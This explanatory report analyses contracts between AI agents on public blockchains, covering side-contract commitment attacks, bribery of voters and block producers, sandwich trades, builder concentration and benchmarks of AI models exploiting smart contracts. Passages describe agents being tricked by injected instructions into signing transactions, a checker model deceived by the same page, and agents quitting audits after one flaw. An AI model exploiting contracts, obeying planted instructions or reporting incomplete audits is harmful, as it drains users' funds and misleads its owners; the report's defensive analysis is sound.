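
Some forms of contracting do eliminate the wasteful equilibria. According to Tewolde and colleagues, these forms tend to divide the gains unequally.

### Why both sides must sign

Two agents who each post a binding promise to pay the other for cooperating, instead of signing one contract together, may still fail to reach an efficient outcome. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2005), by the economists Jackson and Wilkie, showed that this can happen even if making promises costs nothing, everyone has full information and a court enforces every promise. Such promises might seem sufficient because the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome.

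In the main example, two people can each contribute to something that both will use. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. Contributing costs 5.

| A's payoff, then B's | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither player contributes. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.1 for contributing. If B contributes, A gets 2 by contributing too, because the payments cancel out, and 4 − 2.1 = 1.9 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 1.1 by contributing and 0 by holding back. Both should therefore contribute, which seems to solve the dilemma.

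But A can do better by posting different promises. Expecting B to offer 2.1, A promises to return that money if A contributes. This cancels B's offer, so A again does better by not contributing. A also promises to pay B 1.1 if B contributes. B now expects A not to contribute, so B would get −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 from contributing and 0 from not contributing. B therefore contributes alone. A ends up with 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 instead of 2, and the pair's total falls from 4 to 3. B could do the same to A. Each can secure almost 3, but mutual contribution yields only 4 in total, so no set of promises that supports it can give both agents that much.

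The failure comes from each side trying to influence the other's choice, not from hidden information or the cost of drawing up contracts. It also depends on the payoffs. In the swap of computing time, A would have to pay B slightly more than 1 to hand over its hour while A keeps its own, which leaves A with just under 3 − 1 = 2. That is no better than ordinary cooperation. If the lone defector got 3.2 instead of 3, A would gain from making the payment. Jackson and Wilkie identify games in which one-sided promises lead to an efficient outcome, and they find better results with three or more players.

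A contract that requires both signatures stops A from changing its terms alone. If A alters them, the result is a new contract that B has not signed, so no payments apply. Jackson and Wilkie expected institutions to emerge where one-sided promises fail. They named bonding agents, third parties whose rulings bind both sides, and limits on which contracts are permitted. A smart contract that holds two deposits is a bonding agent in this sense. But it offers full protection only if the parties can make no other binding promises to each other. If A can refuse to sign and post its one-sided offer elsewhere on the network, A can still get 2.9.

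### Where the assumptions break

The deposit calculations so far assume that the contract can check what each agent did. It can check actions on the ledger, such as a token transfer or a vote, but somebody has to report whether an agent provided an hour of computing time. If the report catches a defector only half the time, the expected penalty is half the deposit, so the deposit d must exceed 2 instead of 1. A mediator that controlled both machines would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to ensure that its control was complete.

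Payoffs must also be transferable in money. Tewolde and colleagues note that this often isn't possible, as with an object that has sentimental value only to its owner. This is less of a problem for agents that trade computing time, but their deposits have to keep their value. If A and B lock ether worth 1.5 and the price falls by 40%, the deposit is worth 0.9 and defecting is profitable again. A stablecoin reduces this risk. The agents also need enough money for the deposits. An agent with a hundred swaps open at once has to lock more than 100, although it gains only 1 from each.

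It is less certain that losing a deposit will influence an AI agent at all, since the money normally belongs to its owner. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, observe that careful payment schemes can align human workers with a goal, but that how AI agents respond to incentives is less clear and depends on their training. An agent instructed to finish a job at any cost might keep its hour and give up the 1.5 deposit. Its owner would then have a reason to correct or replace it, but the partner in the current swap would get only the compensation. A mediator is safer in this respect, because once an agent has delegated to it, the outcome no longer depends on whether the agent responds to money.

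The terms also have to cover the cases that matter. A contract for "one hour of computing time" might accept an hour on a much slower chip, or an hour that starts after B's job has expired. A could then keep most of its capacity and still get its deposit back. An honest agent could also lose its deposit because of a power cut if nobody wrote an exception for one. People leave many such gaps in ordinary contracts and rely on common sense, trade custom or a judge to fill them. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that AI agents have no inherent layer of common sense, values and standards to guide them when instructions are ambiguous. A smart contract has no such layer either, and pays out according to its code even when both agents can see that the result is wrong. The agents can add a clause that lets them cancel by mutual consent, but the one that stands to receive the deposit has little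 reason to agree.

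## First movers, bribes and side contracts

On a public network, an agent can get around a contract that needs two signatures, because anyone can deploy their own smart contract at any time without the other party's consent. In *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) define a side contract as one that acts for its owner in another game. They object that safety proofs for smart contracts usually assume users can take only the actions the contract offers, and so don't cover the other contracts those users can deploy. Ransomware is similar in that it carries out a threat automatically unless the victim pays.

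### A contract as a cut in the game tree

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) formalize the problem in *Game theory on the blockchain*. They draw a game as a tree in which each branching point belongs to one player and each leaf lists everyone's payoffs. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own future branches. They must leave at least one branch at every branching point, and if they cannot tell two points apart, they must make the same cut at both. However long the contract's code is, only the moves it rules out matter to the other players.

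Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate the effect with a game over a coin. Its owner can hand it over or keep it, and the other player can then start a nuclear war that destroys both. Without contracts, the owner keeps the coin because the other player would not start a war over it. If the other player first deploys a contract that commits them to war if the owner keeps the coin, the owner hands it over because the other player can no longer back down.

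With one contract, the model reproduces the leader-follower game that the economist von Stackelberg described in 1934, in which a dominant firm commits to a strategy and its rival responds. The right to commit first never hurts the player who has it, because that player can always deploy an empty contract.

In the swap of computing time, each agent gets 2 if both hand over their hour and 1 if both keep it. If only one keeps its hour, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 0. A single contract, deployed by A, does not help because the agents act at the same moment, so its terms cannot depend on what B does. If A simply binds itself to cooperate, B keeps its hour and A gets nothing. But if B can deploy a contract too, A's contract can bind A to cooperate if B has bound itself to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. Game theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg game. A mutual contract relies on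 the same conditional promise, but here A writes the terms alone.

Finding the best contract can be very hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for two contracts when every player sees every move. When moves are hidden, even a single contract makes the problem NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the game grows. This difficulty offers little protection because an attacker only needs a profitable contract, which it can find in a small game with simple arithmetic.

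### Extortion in the swap

Suppose A moves first and deploys a contract that cooperates with probability q if B binds itself to cooperate, and otherwise defects. B then gets 2q on average by cooperating and 1 by refusing, so it accepts whenever q is above one half. If B accepts, A gets 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q on average, so A wants the lowest q that B will accept.

| A's promise if B cooperates | B's response | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
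|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate always | Accepts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperate 75% of the time | Accepts | 2.25 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Cooperate 51% of the time | Accepts | 2.49 | 1.02 | 3.51 |
| Cooperate 49% of the time | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A can do this without a random draw by handing over 31 minutes of its hour every time, which gives B about 1.03 and leaves A with about 2.48. A cannot hand over much less, because B can always secure 1 by keeping its own hour.

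B is slightly better off than it would be with no agreement, so this is a mild form of extortion. Compared with an equal contract, B loses almost 1 and A gains about half of that. The rest is lost because A keeps computing time that B needs more than A does. In the coin example, the victim does worse than if contracts did not exist.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends Tennenholtz's result on programs to voluntary conditional commitments in general. Such commitments can support every feasible division between two players that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Both the even split of 2 each and the lopsided split of 2.49 and 1.02 meet this condition, and here the order in which the agents commit determines which one results.

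People do not always accept such terms. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* reports laboratory experiments in which 30% of responders rejected binding offers, and the offers were more equal than theory predicted. The theory was that binding offers would strongly favour the proposer and that responders would accept them. If B rejected the 51% contract in the swap 30% of the time, A would average about 2.04 from it, slightly more than the 2 from an equal offer that B always accepts. Extortion would lose this advantage once about a third of partners refused it.

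### When both race to commit

In the swap, the agent that commits first gets 2.49 and the other gets 1.02, so committing first is worth 1.47. The agents can bid for that position by offering the block producer higher fees. If only the winner pays, the bidding can rise to almost 1.47. Both agents then end up with about 1.02, and the block producer collects nearly everything they gained by cooperating.

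The agents may also commit without seeing each other's contracts. If both deploy the 51% contract, each waits for the other to bind itself to full cooperation. Neither has, so both defect and get 1 each, the same as with no contracts.

Conflicting commitments do more damage when the threats are harsher. In the escrow that destroys all the money unless the buyer confirms delivery, suppose the buyer is committed to never confirming without a discount and the seller to never giving one. After an honest delivery, they end up with −2 and −9 instead of 3 each, although either commitment alone might have benefited the side that made it.

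Conditional commitments can contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Their model avoids the problem by making each commitment depend on the text of the other rather than on the resulting price.

These incentives produce a commitment race, in which each party hurries to bind itself before it knows what the other wants or has already promised. B's obvious defence against extortion is to publish a rule that it will refuse any unequal split. If A reads the rule before deploying, A's best option is to offer an equal contract. If A has already deployed, the rule only lowers B's payoff from 1.02 to 1. B therefore has to publish the rule early, perhaps before meeting A, and A has the same reason to publish its demands early.

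### Games that contracts do not change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can deploy contracts one after another, in any order. The swap fails this test because contracts improve its payoffs, which were 1 each without them. If a game fails the test, the original analysis no longer holds, and someone has to check who gains.

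A game that resists a given number of contracts also resists any smaller number, but it may not resist a larger one. Landis and Schwartzbach construct a three-player game in which one contract changes nothing, but two contracts let the leader coerce another player. Testing a mechanism against a single committed opponent therefore does not show that it is safe.

One of the two escrow designs they also compared closely resembles the escrow in which a contract checks a file's fingerprint after a complaint. The seller can deploy a side contract that delivers the file only if the buyer has bound itself to complain falsely. Suppose the file is worth 10 to the buyer and costs 7, and the buyer's deposit is 2. If the buyer gives in, it gets the file but loses its deposit, and ends up with 10 − 7 − 2 = 1. If it refuses, the seller sends nothing and the buyer gets its money back, ending up with 0, so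 it gives in. With a deposit of 5, giving in would leave the buyer with −2, so it would refuse. But in the fuller version of the design, where a party can also submit garbage, the threat works at any deposit.

The seller gains nothing from this attack, because the lost deposit does not go to the seller. The result depends on the assumption that indifferent players choose whatever hurts the others most. That assumption is a sensible precaution in security work, but the attack is less likely between agents that only want money.

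The other escrow design is resilient. An oracle settles disputes, and the buyer and seller each put up a further deposit when they go to it. Since the oracle sometimes makes mistakes, a seller that forces a false dispute might lose it. The proof requires the oracle to be wrong less than half the time and the deposits to be within a certain range, which includes a deposit equal to the price.

Auctions are more vulnerable to a bidder who commits first through a contract. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies bidders who compete for identical items, such as places in the next block. Suppose three bidders value a place at 6, 8 and 10, and there are two places. Normally the two highest bidders each pay just over 6. The highest bidder can instead deploy a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two bind themselves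 to bid even less, and otherwise places the bidder's normal bid. If they comply, the highest bidder gets one place and the other two draw lots for the second.

| Value of a place to the bidder | Payoff in the normal auction | Average payoff with the side contract |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |

All three bidders prefer the side contract, while the seller's revenue falls from about 12 to almost nothing. The attack works on first-price auctions, second-price auctions and EIP-1559, the fee system Ethereum adopted in 2021. Under EIP-1559, each user pays a base fee, which the network destroys, plus an optional tip to the block producer. The attack removes nearly all the tips.

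The valuations must be fairly close together. Suppose there are n bidders and m places, and the leader guarantees k of those places to itself and selected bidders. Ignoring the base fee, it is enough that the kth-highest valuation divided by the highest losing one is below (n − k)/(n − m). In the example, this ratio is 10/6, which is below the limit of 2/1. The leader can give the guaranteed places to bidders who value them unusually highly and would otherwise refuse the lottery. The analysis also assumes that bidders know one another's valuations and don't mind risk. For valuations spread evenly over a range, the proof covers auctions with up to 53% more bidders than places.

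*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) applies the idea to trades on decentralised exchanges. Suppose a trade is worth 1 to a user in the next block and 0.9 in the block after it. Without contracts, the next block producer can charge only 0.1, which is what the user loses by waiting, because a later producer might charge nothing. With contracts, the next producer commits to serving the user for free if any later producer commits to a price below 1. Undercutting then earns the later producers nothing, so they may as well commit to a price of 1. The user can no longer gain by waiting and pays the next producer 1.

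This result requires a known order of producers, which Ethereum publishes a short time ahead. It also assumes that everyone knows what the trade is worth, that the user can choose among producers, and that the next producer commits before everyone else. The later producers earn nothing whether they comply or not, although the leader could offer them a small payment. Landis and Schwartzbach did not consider the attack feasible in 2024, partly because most networks let contracts use only a limited set of instructions. They published it as a warning about more capable networks.

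### A bribe that costs nothing

A side contract can also corrupt a vote. Some smart contracts get outside facts from a vote among many people, with rewards for those who agree with the majority. If everyone expects the others to tell the truth, each voter does best to tell the truth too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack on such schemes that the computer scientist Andrew Miller devised. P is the normal reward and epsilon is a small extra sum.

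Suppose the reward is 10. A briber promises 11 to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses.

| A voter's payoff | Votes for the true answer | Votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| The majority votes for the true answer | 10 | 11 |
| The majority votes for the false answer | 0 | 10 |

Voting falsely is now better in both rows. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail does best by joining it. If all voters reason this way, the false answer wins, the scheme pays them 10 each, and the briber owes nothing.

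The promise has to be credible, and a smart contract can make it so. With 100 voters, the briber might lock 1,100 in the contract and get it all back if the attack succeeds. If the attack fails because 51 voters vote honestly, the briber owes 539 to the 49 who took the bribe. Voters who are honest on principle, or who never hear of the offer, therefore make the attack risky.

Buterin applied the same reasoning to Bitcoin, where a block then earned its producer 25 bitcoins. An attacker could promise to pay 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who extended the attacker's version of the ledger, if that version lost. Buterin acknowledged that Bitcoin had survived despite this, and suggested that enough producers might be altruistic to make attackers doubt that they would succeed.

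Later work suggests that bribing block producers is cheaper and easier to organise than it had seemed. Newman (2023) found in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* that an earlier estimate of the cost was too high. Each small producer hardly affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage, so a small bribe can be enough. *Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) proves that, in its model, posting a contract that recruits a coalition against the network is an equilibrium, and so is joining it. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) implements bribery contracts for Ethereum, including one that pays block producers to leave, which increases the briber's share of those that remain. The calculated optimal bribe was 9.23 ether, or about $34,225, per producer. The working code shows that such a market is technically possible, but the price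 depends on producers responding to money as the model assumes.

### Partial remedies

Buterin considers several ways to protect the vote from bribery. Voters can put up large deposits and lose them if they are in a narrow minority. The briber then has to promise more than the deposit, which excludes attackers with little money, but a rich one still pays nothing if it wins. The next vote can also decide who earned a reward in this one, so that the briber must corrupt every later vote too. But if it credibly promises to pay for one later corrupt vote, voters in all the earlier rounds have a reason to give the false answer. Voters could also agree to split their votes so that the true answer narrowly wins and the minority collects the bribe. The agreement would collapse, because each voter would gain by switching to the false answer.

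Simultaneous signing only partly solves the problem for agreements between agents, because A can refuse to sign and deploy the 51% contract instead. Other proposals regulate how players make commitments. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) starts from Jackson and Wilkie's finding that one-sided promises can spoil a good outcome. In its model, players can pledge money only in small, capped steps over several rounds. *Sequential commitment games* gives an order of commitments that always leads to an efficient outcome with two players, but the result fails with four. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proves that a suitable protocol can always achieve efficiency, then asks where the commitment devices come from. On a public network, the agents supply their own devices, and no designer can confine them to the protocol.

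An agreement could contain a clause that voids it, or takes a party's deposit, if that party has deployed a side contract. The clause works only if somebody finds the side contract, which may sit on another network or under an address nobody connects with its owner. The attacker also has an easier task. As Landis and Schwartzbach note, a threatening contract only has to check whether the victim deployed one exact program. The clause has to recognise every program that would have a forbidden effect, which no general method can do. Even a narrower goal can be impossible. Landis and Schwartzbach cite a proof by Chung and Shi that no fee system can both make honest bidding the best choice for users and rule out profitable side deals between a user and a block producer.

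Secret voting is another defense against bribery, because a briber cannot reward a vote it cannot see. Kalai and colleagues include a similar protection in their model, where a player may act without committing and no opponent's device can react to the action it chose. A voter must also be unable to prove how it voted, or it can sell the proof. Even then, it could hand its voting key to the briber. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to audit the count, and allowing such audits is one of the main reasons for voting on a public ledger.

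A network could instead limit what contracts can do, for example by preventing them from reading other contracts. This would block many of these attacks, but also the useful promise to cooperate if and only if the partner does. It would also affect participants unequally, because a large company can still commit through its reputation. *From PBS to ePBS* (2026) finds this imbalance on Ethereum, where large staking pools earn more than anonymous solo block producers because only the pools can make credible commitments. The study examines whether trusted hardware, a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it runs, could give solo producers a limited ability to commit. Such hardware requires no change to the network's rules, so agents could also use it to get around a ban on conditional contracts.

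## Transaction ordering, faulty code and hijacked agents

Two agents that sign the same contract and deploy no side contracts still depend on a block producer to record their transactions and on the contract's code to work as they expect. Each also depends on the other agent still acting for its owner.

### A sandwich trade, step by step

An agent often has to exchange one token for another, for instance to get the stablecoin a seller accepts. It usually trades with a pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and sets the price by a formula. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 units of token A and 1,000 of token B, charges no fee, and keeps the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000. An agent sells 100 A to the pool, which brings it to 1,100 A. The pool must now hold 1,000,000/1,100 = 909.1 B, so it pays the agent the other 90.9 B.

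The order normally waits in a public queue before it enters the ledger. A trader who sees it there can sell 50 A just before it executes and use the proceeds to buy A back just after.

| Step | A in the pool | B in the pool | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Trader sells 50 A | 1,050 | 952.4 | 47.6 B to the trader |
| Agent sells 100 A | 1,150 | 869.6 | 82.8 B to the agent |
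| Trader sells 47.6 B | 1,090.3 | 917.2 | 59.7 A to the trader |

The trader ends up with 9.7 A more than it started with, and the agent gets 8.1 B less than it expected. This is a sandwich attack. The trader takes almost no risk if the three trades enter one block in this order, and whoever assembles the block can guarantee that.

The agent can protect itself by setting a minimum amount of B it will accept. If it refuses anything below 90 B, the trader can sell only about 5.3 A first and gains about 1.1 A. But a strict minimum also cancels the order when an innocent trade moves the price too far, such as another agent selling 6 A first. A cancelled order is a problem for an agent that has to pay somebody by a deadline.

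Sandwich attacks cost Ethereum traders about $60 million a year, according to a CoinDesk article that the crypto exchange LCX republished. The article reports 60,000 to 90,000 attacks a month between November 2024 and October 2025, which works out at roughly $55 to $85 per attack. One trading bot, jaredfromsubway.eth, was linked to about 70% of them.

### A mediator that can simulate everyone else

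Sun and colleagues describe the block producer as a mediator, because agents' signed commitments take effect only when it includes them in a block, and in the order it chooses. The mediator in the swap of computing time followed a plan that both agents knew in advance, but a block producer orders transactions without one. It can run all the waiting transactions on its own copy of the ledger, try a trade of its own in every position, and keep the most profitable version.

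Simulation helped agents cooperate when each program could run the other. Here only the block producer can run simulations, and it can run as many as it likes. Sun and colleagues conclude that a mediator with this ability may exploit the agents it serves.

The same problem affects auctions. Suppose two agents bid 10 and 6 in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. An honest auctioneer charges 6, but one that has seen both bids can add a fake bid of 9.9 and charge 9.9. The winner cannot tell the fake bid from a real one. Sun and colleagues also expect agents to attack the mediator's sources of information, for example by flooding the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives.

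### Hiding an order until its place is fixed

One remedy is a sealed order. The agent first posts a cryptographic fingerprint of its order, mixed with a random number so that nobody can find the order by testing likely ones. Once the fingerprint is recorded in the ledger, the agent reveals the order and a contract checks that the two match. The contract then has to execute the orders in the sequence in which their fingerprints were recorded, or all at one price. Otherwise traders could sandwich the revealed order. This method takes two transactions and a wait. It also lets the agent watch the price and reveal the order only if the trade still suits it, so the contract needs to hold a deposit that the agent loses if it doesn't reveal.

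With an encrypted queue, the agent doesn't have to return to reveal its order. It encrypts the order, and a committee whose members each hold part of the decryption key opens it only after the block producer has fixed the sequence. If enough members collude, they can read orders early and trade on them, and outsiders would find this hard to prove. Encryption may also leave the sender's address and the time visible, which would let others guess the order of an agent that buys the same token at the same hour every day.

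The simplest option is to skip the public queue and send the order privately to a company that assembles blocks. The agent then has to trust that company instead of everyone watching the queue. Attackers have still sandwiched orders sent this way. Private orders also give the receiving company an advantage over its competitors, which has helped concentrate the market.

### Who builds the blocks

Ethereum's block producers, called proposers, mostly no longer assemble blocks themselves. Specialised traders look for profitable trades and send them to builders, who assemble whole blocks and bid to have them chosen. The proposer takes the highest bid. Separating these jobs lets a small proposer earn its share of MEV without running a trading operation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of MEV, reports that over 85% of blocks were built this way within two months of Ethereum's move to its present system of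 deposits in September 2022, and that proposers kept about 90% of the profits. The separation changes who gets the money but does not protect an agent whose order is sandwiched.

It also produced a market with very few builders. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) found that the three largest built 85.9% of blocks and took 86.8% of the MEV from January 2024 to April 2025. The paper reports a Herfindahl index of 3,186 for builders. The index is the sum of the squared market shares in percent, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and three equal firms score about 3,333. The builders' index was 2.5 times that of block producers before September 2022.

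The market has since become more concentrated, if one day is a fair sample. For about a day of blocks in June 2026, Rated Network's *PBS Landscape* put Titan's share at 50.6%, BuilderNet's at 29.9% and Quasar's at 15.5%. The index for those shares is about 3,700. On BNB Chain, a rival network with a similar market, two builders account for over 87% of blocks, according to *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026).

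Titan's lead may be larger than its share of blocks suggests. Greenfield Capital, an investor in Titan's parent company, estimates that Titan takes 80 to 85% of the profit left to builders. Greenfield attributes builders' success largely to access to valuable orders, and describes how suppliers of these orders, such as jaredfromsubway.eth, came to prefer Titan after a competitor, beaverbuild, moved to BuilderNet.

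This concentration matters for any contract with a deadline. Suppose the contract for the swap of computing time returns an agent's deposit of 1.5 only if the agent submits proof of delivery in time, and otherwise gives it to the partner. A dishonest partner gains 1.5 if an honest agent's proof arrives late, so it can offer builders any amount below 1.5 to leave the proof out. If this works, the honest agent loses its deposit even though the contract's code ran correctly.

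The defence is a longer deadline, because one willing builder is enough to get the proof recorded. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. Based on June 2026 shares, and assuming each block's builder is drawn independently, Titan would have about a 0.1% chance of building all of the next ten blocks. The top three builders together would have about a 66% chance of building all ten, but less than a 2% chance of building all of the next hundred. A two-minute deadline is therefore weak if those three act together, but a one-hour deadline is fairly safe as long as the small builders don't join them.

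Ethereum's developers are moving the separation of proposers and builders into the network's own rules. A builder will commit to a block before revealing its contents, a committee will confirm that the builder revealed them on time, and the network itself will handle the payment to the proposer (Frances, 2026, *Ethereum News*). This protects proposers and builders from each other, but the builder still sees the agents' orders. The developers activated the upgrade on one test network in October 2026 and scheduled it for a second on 15 December, but had not set a date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

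A later proposal called inclusion lists would address the late proof more directly by making it harder for builders to leave out valid transactions. At the same meeting, some developers wanted to drop the proposal to make room for protection against quantum computers, and the group put off the decision.

### What AI models can do to a contract

A smart contract binds agents to its code, including the mistakes. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from users of Balancer, a trading application, by exploiting code that rounded numbers in the wrong direction. These users had agreed only to let the contract hold their tokens, but the network processes any transaction the code allows, whether or not the users intended it.

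AI tools now help write such code. Xia and colleagues mention a $1.78 million loss at the lending service Moonwell, caused by a misconfigured price oracle. A record of changes to the affected component listed an AI tool as co-author, although Moonwell did not blame AI-written code.

Several groups have tested how well AI models attack contracts, always on simulated copies of a ledger. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research programme with Anthropic, published SCONE-bench in December 2025. It consists of 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm followed with EVMbench, which also measures whether models can find and repair flaws. These are the best results in each test:

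| Test | Successful attacks | Flaws found | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025, recent cases only | 19 of 34 | not measured | not measured |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 71% | 46% | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 0 of 110 attempts | 65% | not measured |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 of 12 | not measured | not measured |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 44% (share of profit) | 38% | 23% |

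Models have improved quickly on the same test. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports a score of 71.0% on attack for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out just over six months earlier. The scores for finding and repairing flaws come from the first release of the benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The audit firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws marked as highly severe in EVMbench could not be exploited in practice. With about 120 flaws in the set, four errors would not change the overall results much.

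The row of zeros, from *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026), is a more serious challenge. The researchers suspected that models had seen many of EVMbench's flaws in training, since auditors had published most of them before August 2025. They therefore tested five agents, each a combination of model and software, on 22 incidents that happened after all the models were released. The agents got no hints and had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. None completed a profitable attack, although the best agent recognised 65% of the flaws.

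Two months later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite result in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, which tested models on 12 incidents reported after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Peng and colleagues did not test this model. The conditions were also easier in some ways, because the model had eight attempts at each contract, and SCONE-bench as first published gave agents a large starting balance. The test was Anthropic's own and covered only 12 contracts. Still, memory of published attacks cannot easily explain the model's success, so the result of zero from March is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

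All 12 contracts were known to be faulty, but a real attacker has to find such contracts first. Xiao and colleagues tried this in October 2025 with 2,849 recent contracts that had no known flaws. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the same two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Checking every contract with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, so an attacker would have made a profit of only $218. Both models are now well behind the best, so these figures are a lower limit on what such a search would yield today. Somebody else exploited one of the flaws four days after the models found it and took about $1,000.

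A contract that two agents write for a single swap worth a few dollars is hardly worth attacking when each flaw costs $1,738 to find. But if ten thousand pairs of agents copy a popular template, one flaw exposes all their deposits. The template has probably had more testing, though, and its developers can run the same $1.22 check before anyone uses it.

A flaw in the contract also changes the payoffs of the agreement. An agent that cooperates in the swap gets 2, but one that has found a way to empty the contract can get 4.5 by keeping its own hour, using its partner's, recovering its own deposit and taking its partner's deposit. Raising the deposits usually deters cheating, but here it increases the payoff from cheating.

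### Repair is harder than attack

One defense is to have AI models find and fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 541 real incidents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% for identifying flaws. When told the flaw's type and location, it captured an average of 43.7% of the original attacker's profit, at a cost of $2.39 per case. It repaired only 23.4% of the contracts in the repair test.

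A repair has to stop the attack without affecting honest users, but models often managed only the first part. GPT-5.5 blocked the attack in 47.9% of cases, but half of those repairs broke something else. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% of its repairs also let all the legitimate transactions through. An agreement repaired in this way would protect the agents' money from theft but prevent the agents from using it.

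Finding a flaw may be harder than repairing it. Peng and colleagues left repair out of their tests because EVMbench's data suggested that most of the difficulty of repair lay in detecting the flaw. Defenders also have to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one, but OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped looking after they found the first.

Many contracts cannot be repaired. Of Huang and colleagues' 541 cases, only 153 used a design that lets somebody replace the code after deployment. The other 388 (72%) will run the same faulty code for as long as the network exists. Their users' only recourse is to withdraw their money, if the code allows it.

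Agents use smart contracts so that neither side can change the terms, but a developer who can repair a contract can also rewrite it to pay out both deposits to itself. Agents must then trust the developer as well as the code. A compulsory delay before each change gives agents time to read the new version and leave, but it also gives an attacker time to work out what the change is meant to fix. For a deposit locked for an hour, well-tested code that nobody can change is probably the better choice. The case for a trusted repairer is stronger when money stays in a contract for years, because the chance that somebody will find a flaw keeps growing.

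### An agent that signs away its money

The third weakness is the agent itself. An attacker may steal its private key or trick it into signing a harmful transaction. Language models are especially vulnerable to such tricks because they read web pages and product descriptions written by strangers, who can include instructions in the text. The network accepts the agent's signature regardless of why the agent signed.

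The bot jaredfromsubway.eth, which had profited from sandwiching other traders, lost more than $7.5 million to an attacker who tricked it. On Ethereum, an account can approve another address to withdraw some of its tokens, and the bot gave such approvals as part of its trades. According to a report that LCX republished, the attacker's early trades used up the approvals at once, so nothing looked wrong. Later trades left the approvals open, and the attacker used them to withdraw ether and stablecoins. Nothing suggests that a language model ran the bot, but an agent with a wallet faces the same danger.

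Smart accounts can limit the damage through spending limits and expiry dates. Suppose an owner keeps $10,000 in a smart account and gives the agent a temporary key that can spend $100 a day for a week. A thief who steals the key on the first day can take at most $700, and less if the owner notices and cancels the key. A list of permitted recipients would reduce the loss further.

A spending limit has to cover approvals as well as payments. A limit on payments alone would have allowed the approvals that led to the bot's losses, because no money moved when the bot granted them. It is safer to count the full approved amount as spent and cancel any unused approval when the trade ends.

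The limits should also be enforced outside the model. Xia and colleagues point out that developers can prove in advance how a simple rule-based program will behave, but cannot do so for a language model with 13 billion parameters. With separate signing, the model only proposes a transaction. Another program, which holds the key, checks the proposal against the owner's rules and signs or refuses. Payments above a threshold can require a second signature from a person. Separate signing works only if the checker examines the transaction itself. A second AI model that reads the first one's explanation, or the same poisoned web page, may be deceived in the same way.

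Wallet rules are code too, so they can contain flaws. Xia and colleagues cite an analysis by Qi and colleagues, which found that combining two Ethereum standards for programmable accounts allows attacks that neither standard allows alone. An agent may also depend on an outside model, a data supplier and a wallet company at once. Gong therefore argues that an owner has to ask whether every step with financial consequences stayed within the agent's mandate, and calls the aim "bounded autonomy".

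These limits protect the owner more than the agent's partner. Suppose a thief controls one agent in the swap, keeps that agent's hour and uses the partner's. The contract takes the 1.5 deposit, but the money belongs to the owner, so no penalty, however large, deters the thief. The partner receives the deposit and ends up with 1.5 instead of 2. A strict spending limit can also prevent an agreement, because an agent that may spend only 1 a day cannot lock a deposit of 1.5.

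The contract also cannot excuse an agent whose owner reports a theft. The ledger shows the same valid signature whether a thief or the owner's agent broke the promise, so a cheat could falsely report a theft. The contract has to take the deposit in both cases, so an honest owner loses it after a real theft.

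## Deposits and the checking of work

A smart contract can take an agent's deposit, called a stake, only after somebody establishes that the agent broke its promise. Taking all or part of the stake is called slashing. For AI work, a party called a checker usually has to test whether the agent did the work it claims. Checking a job can take as much work as doing it, so most designs check a few jobs at random and rely on the stake to discourage cheating on the rest.

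### How large a stake has to be

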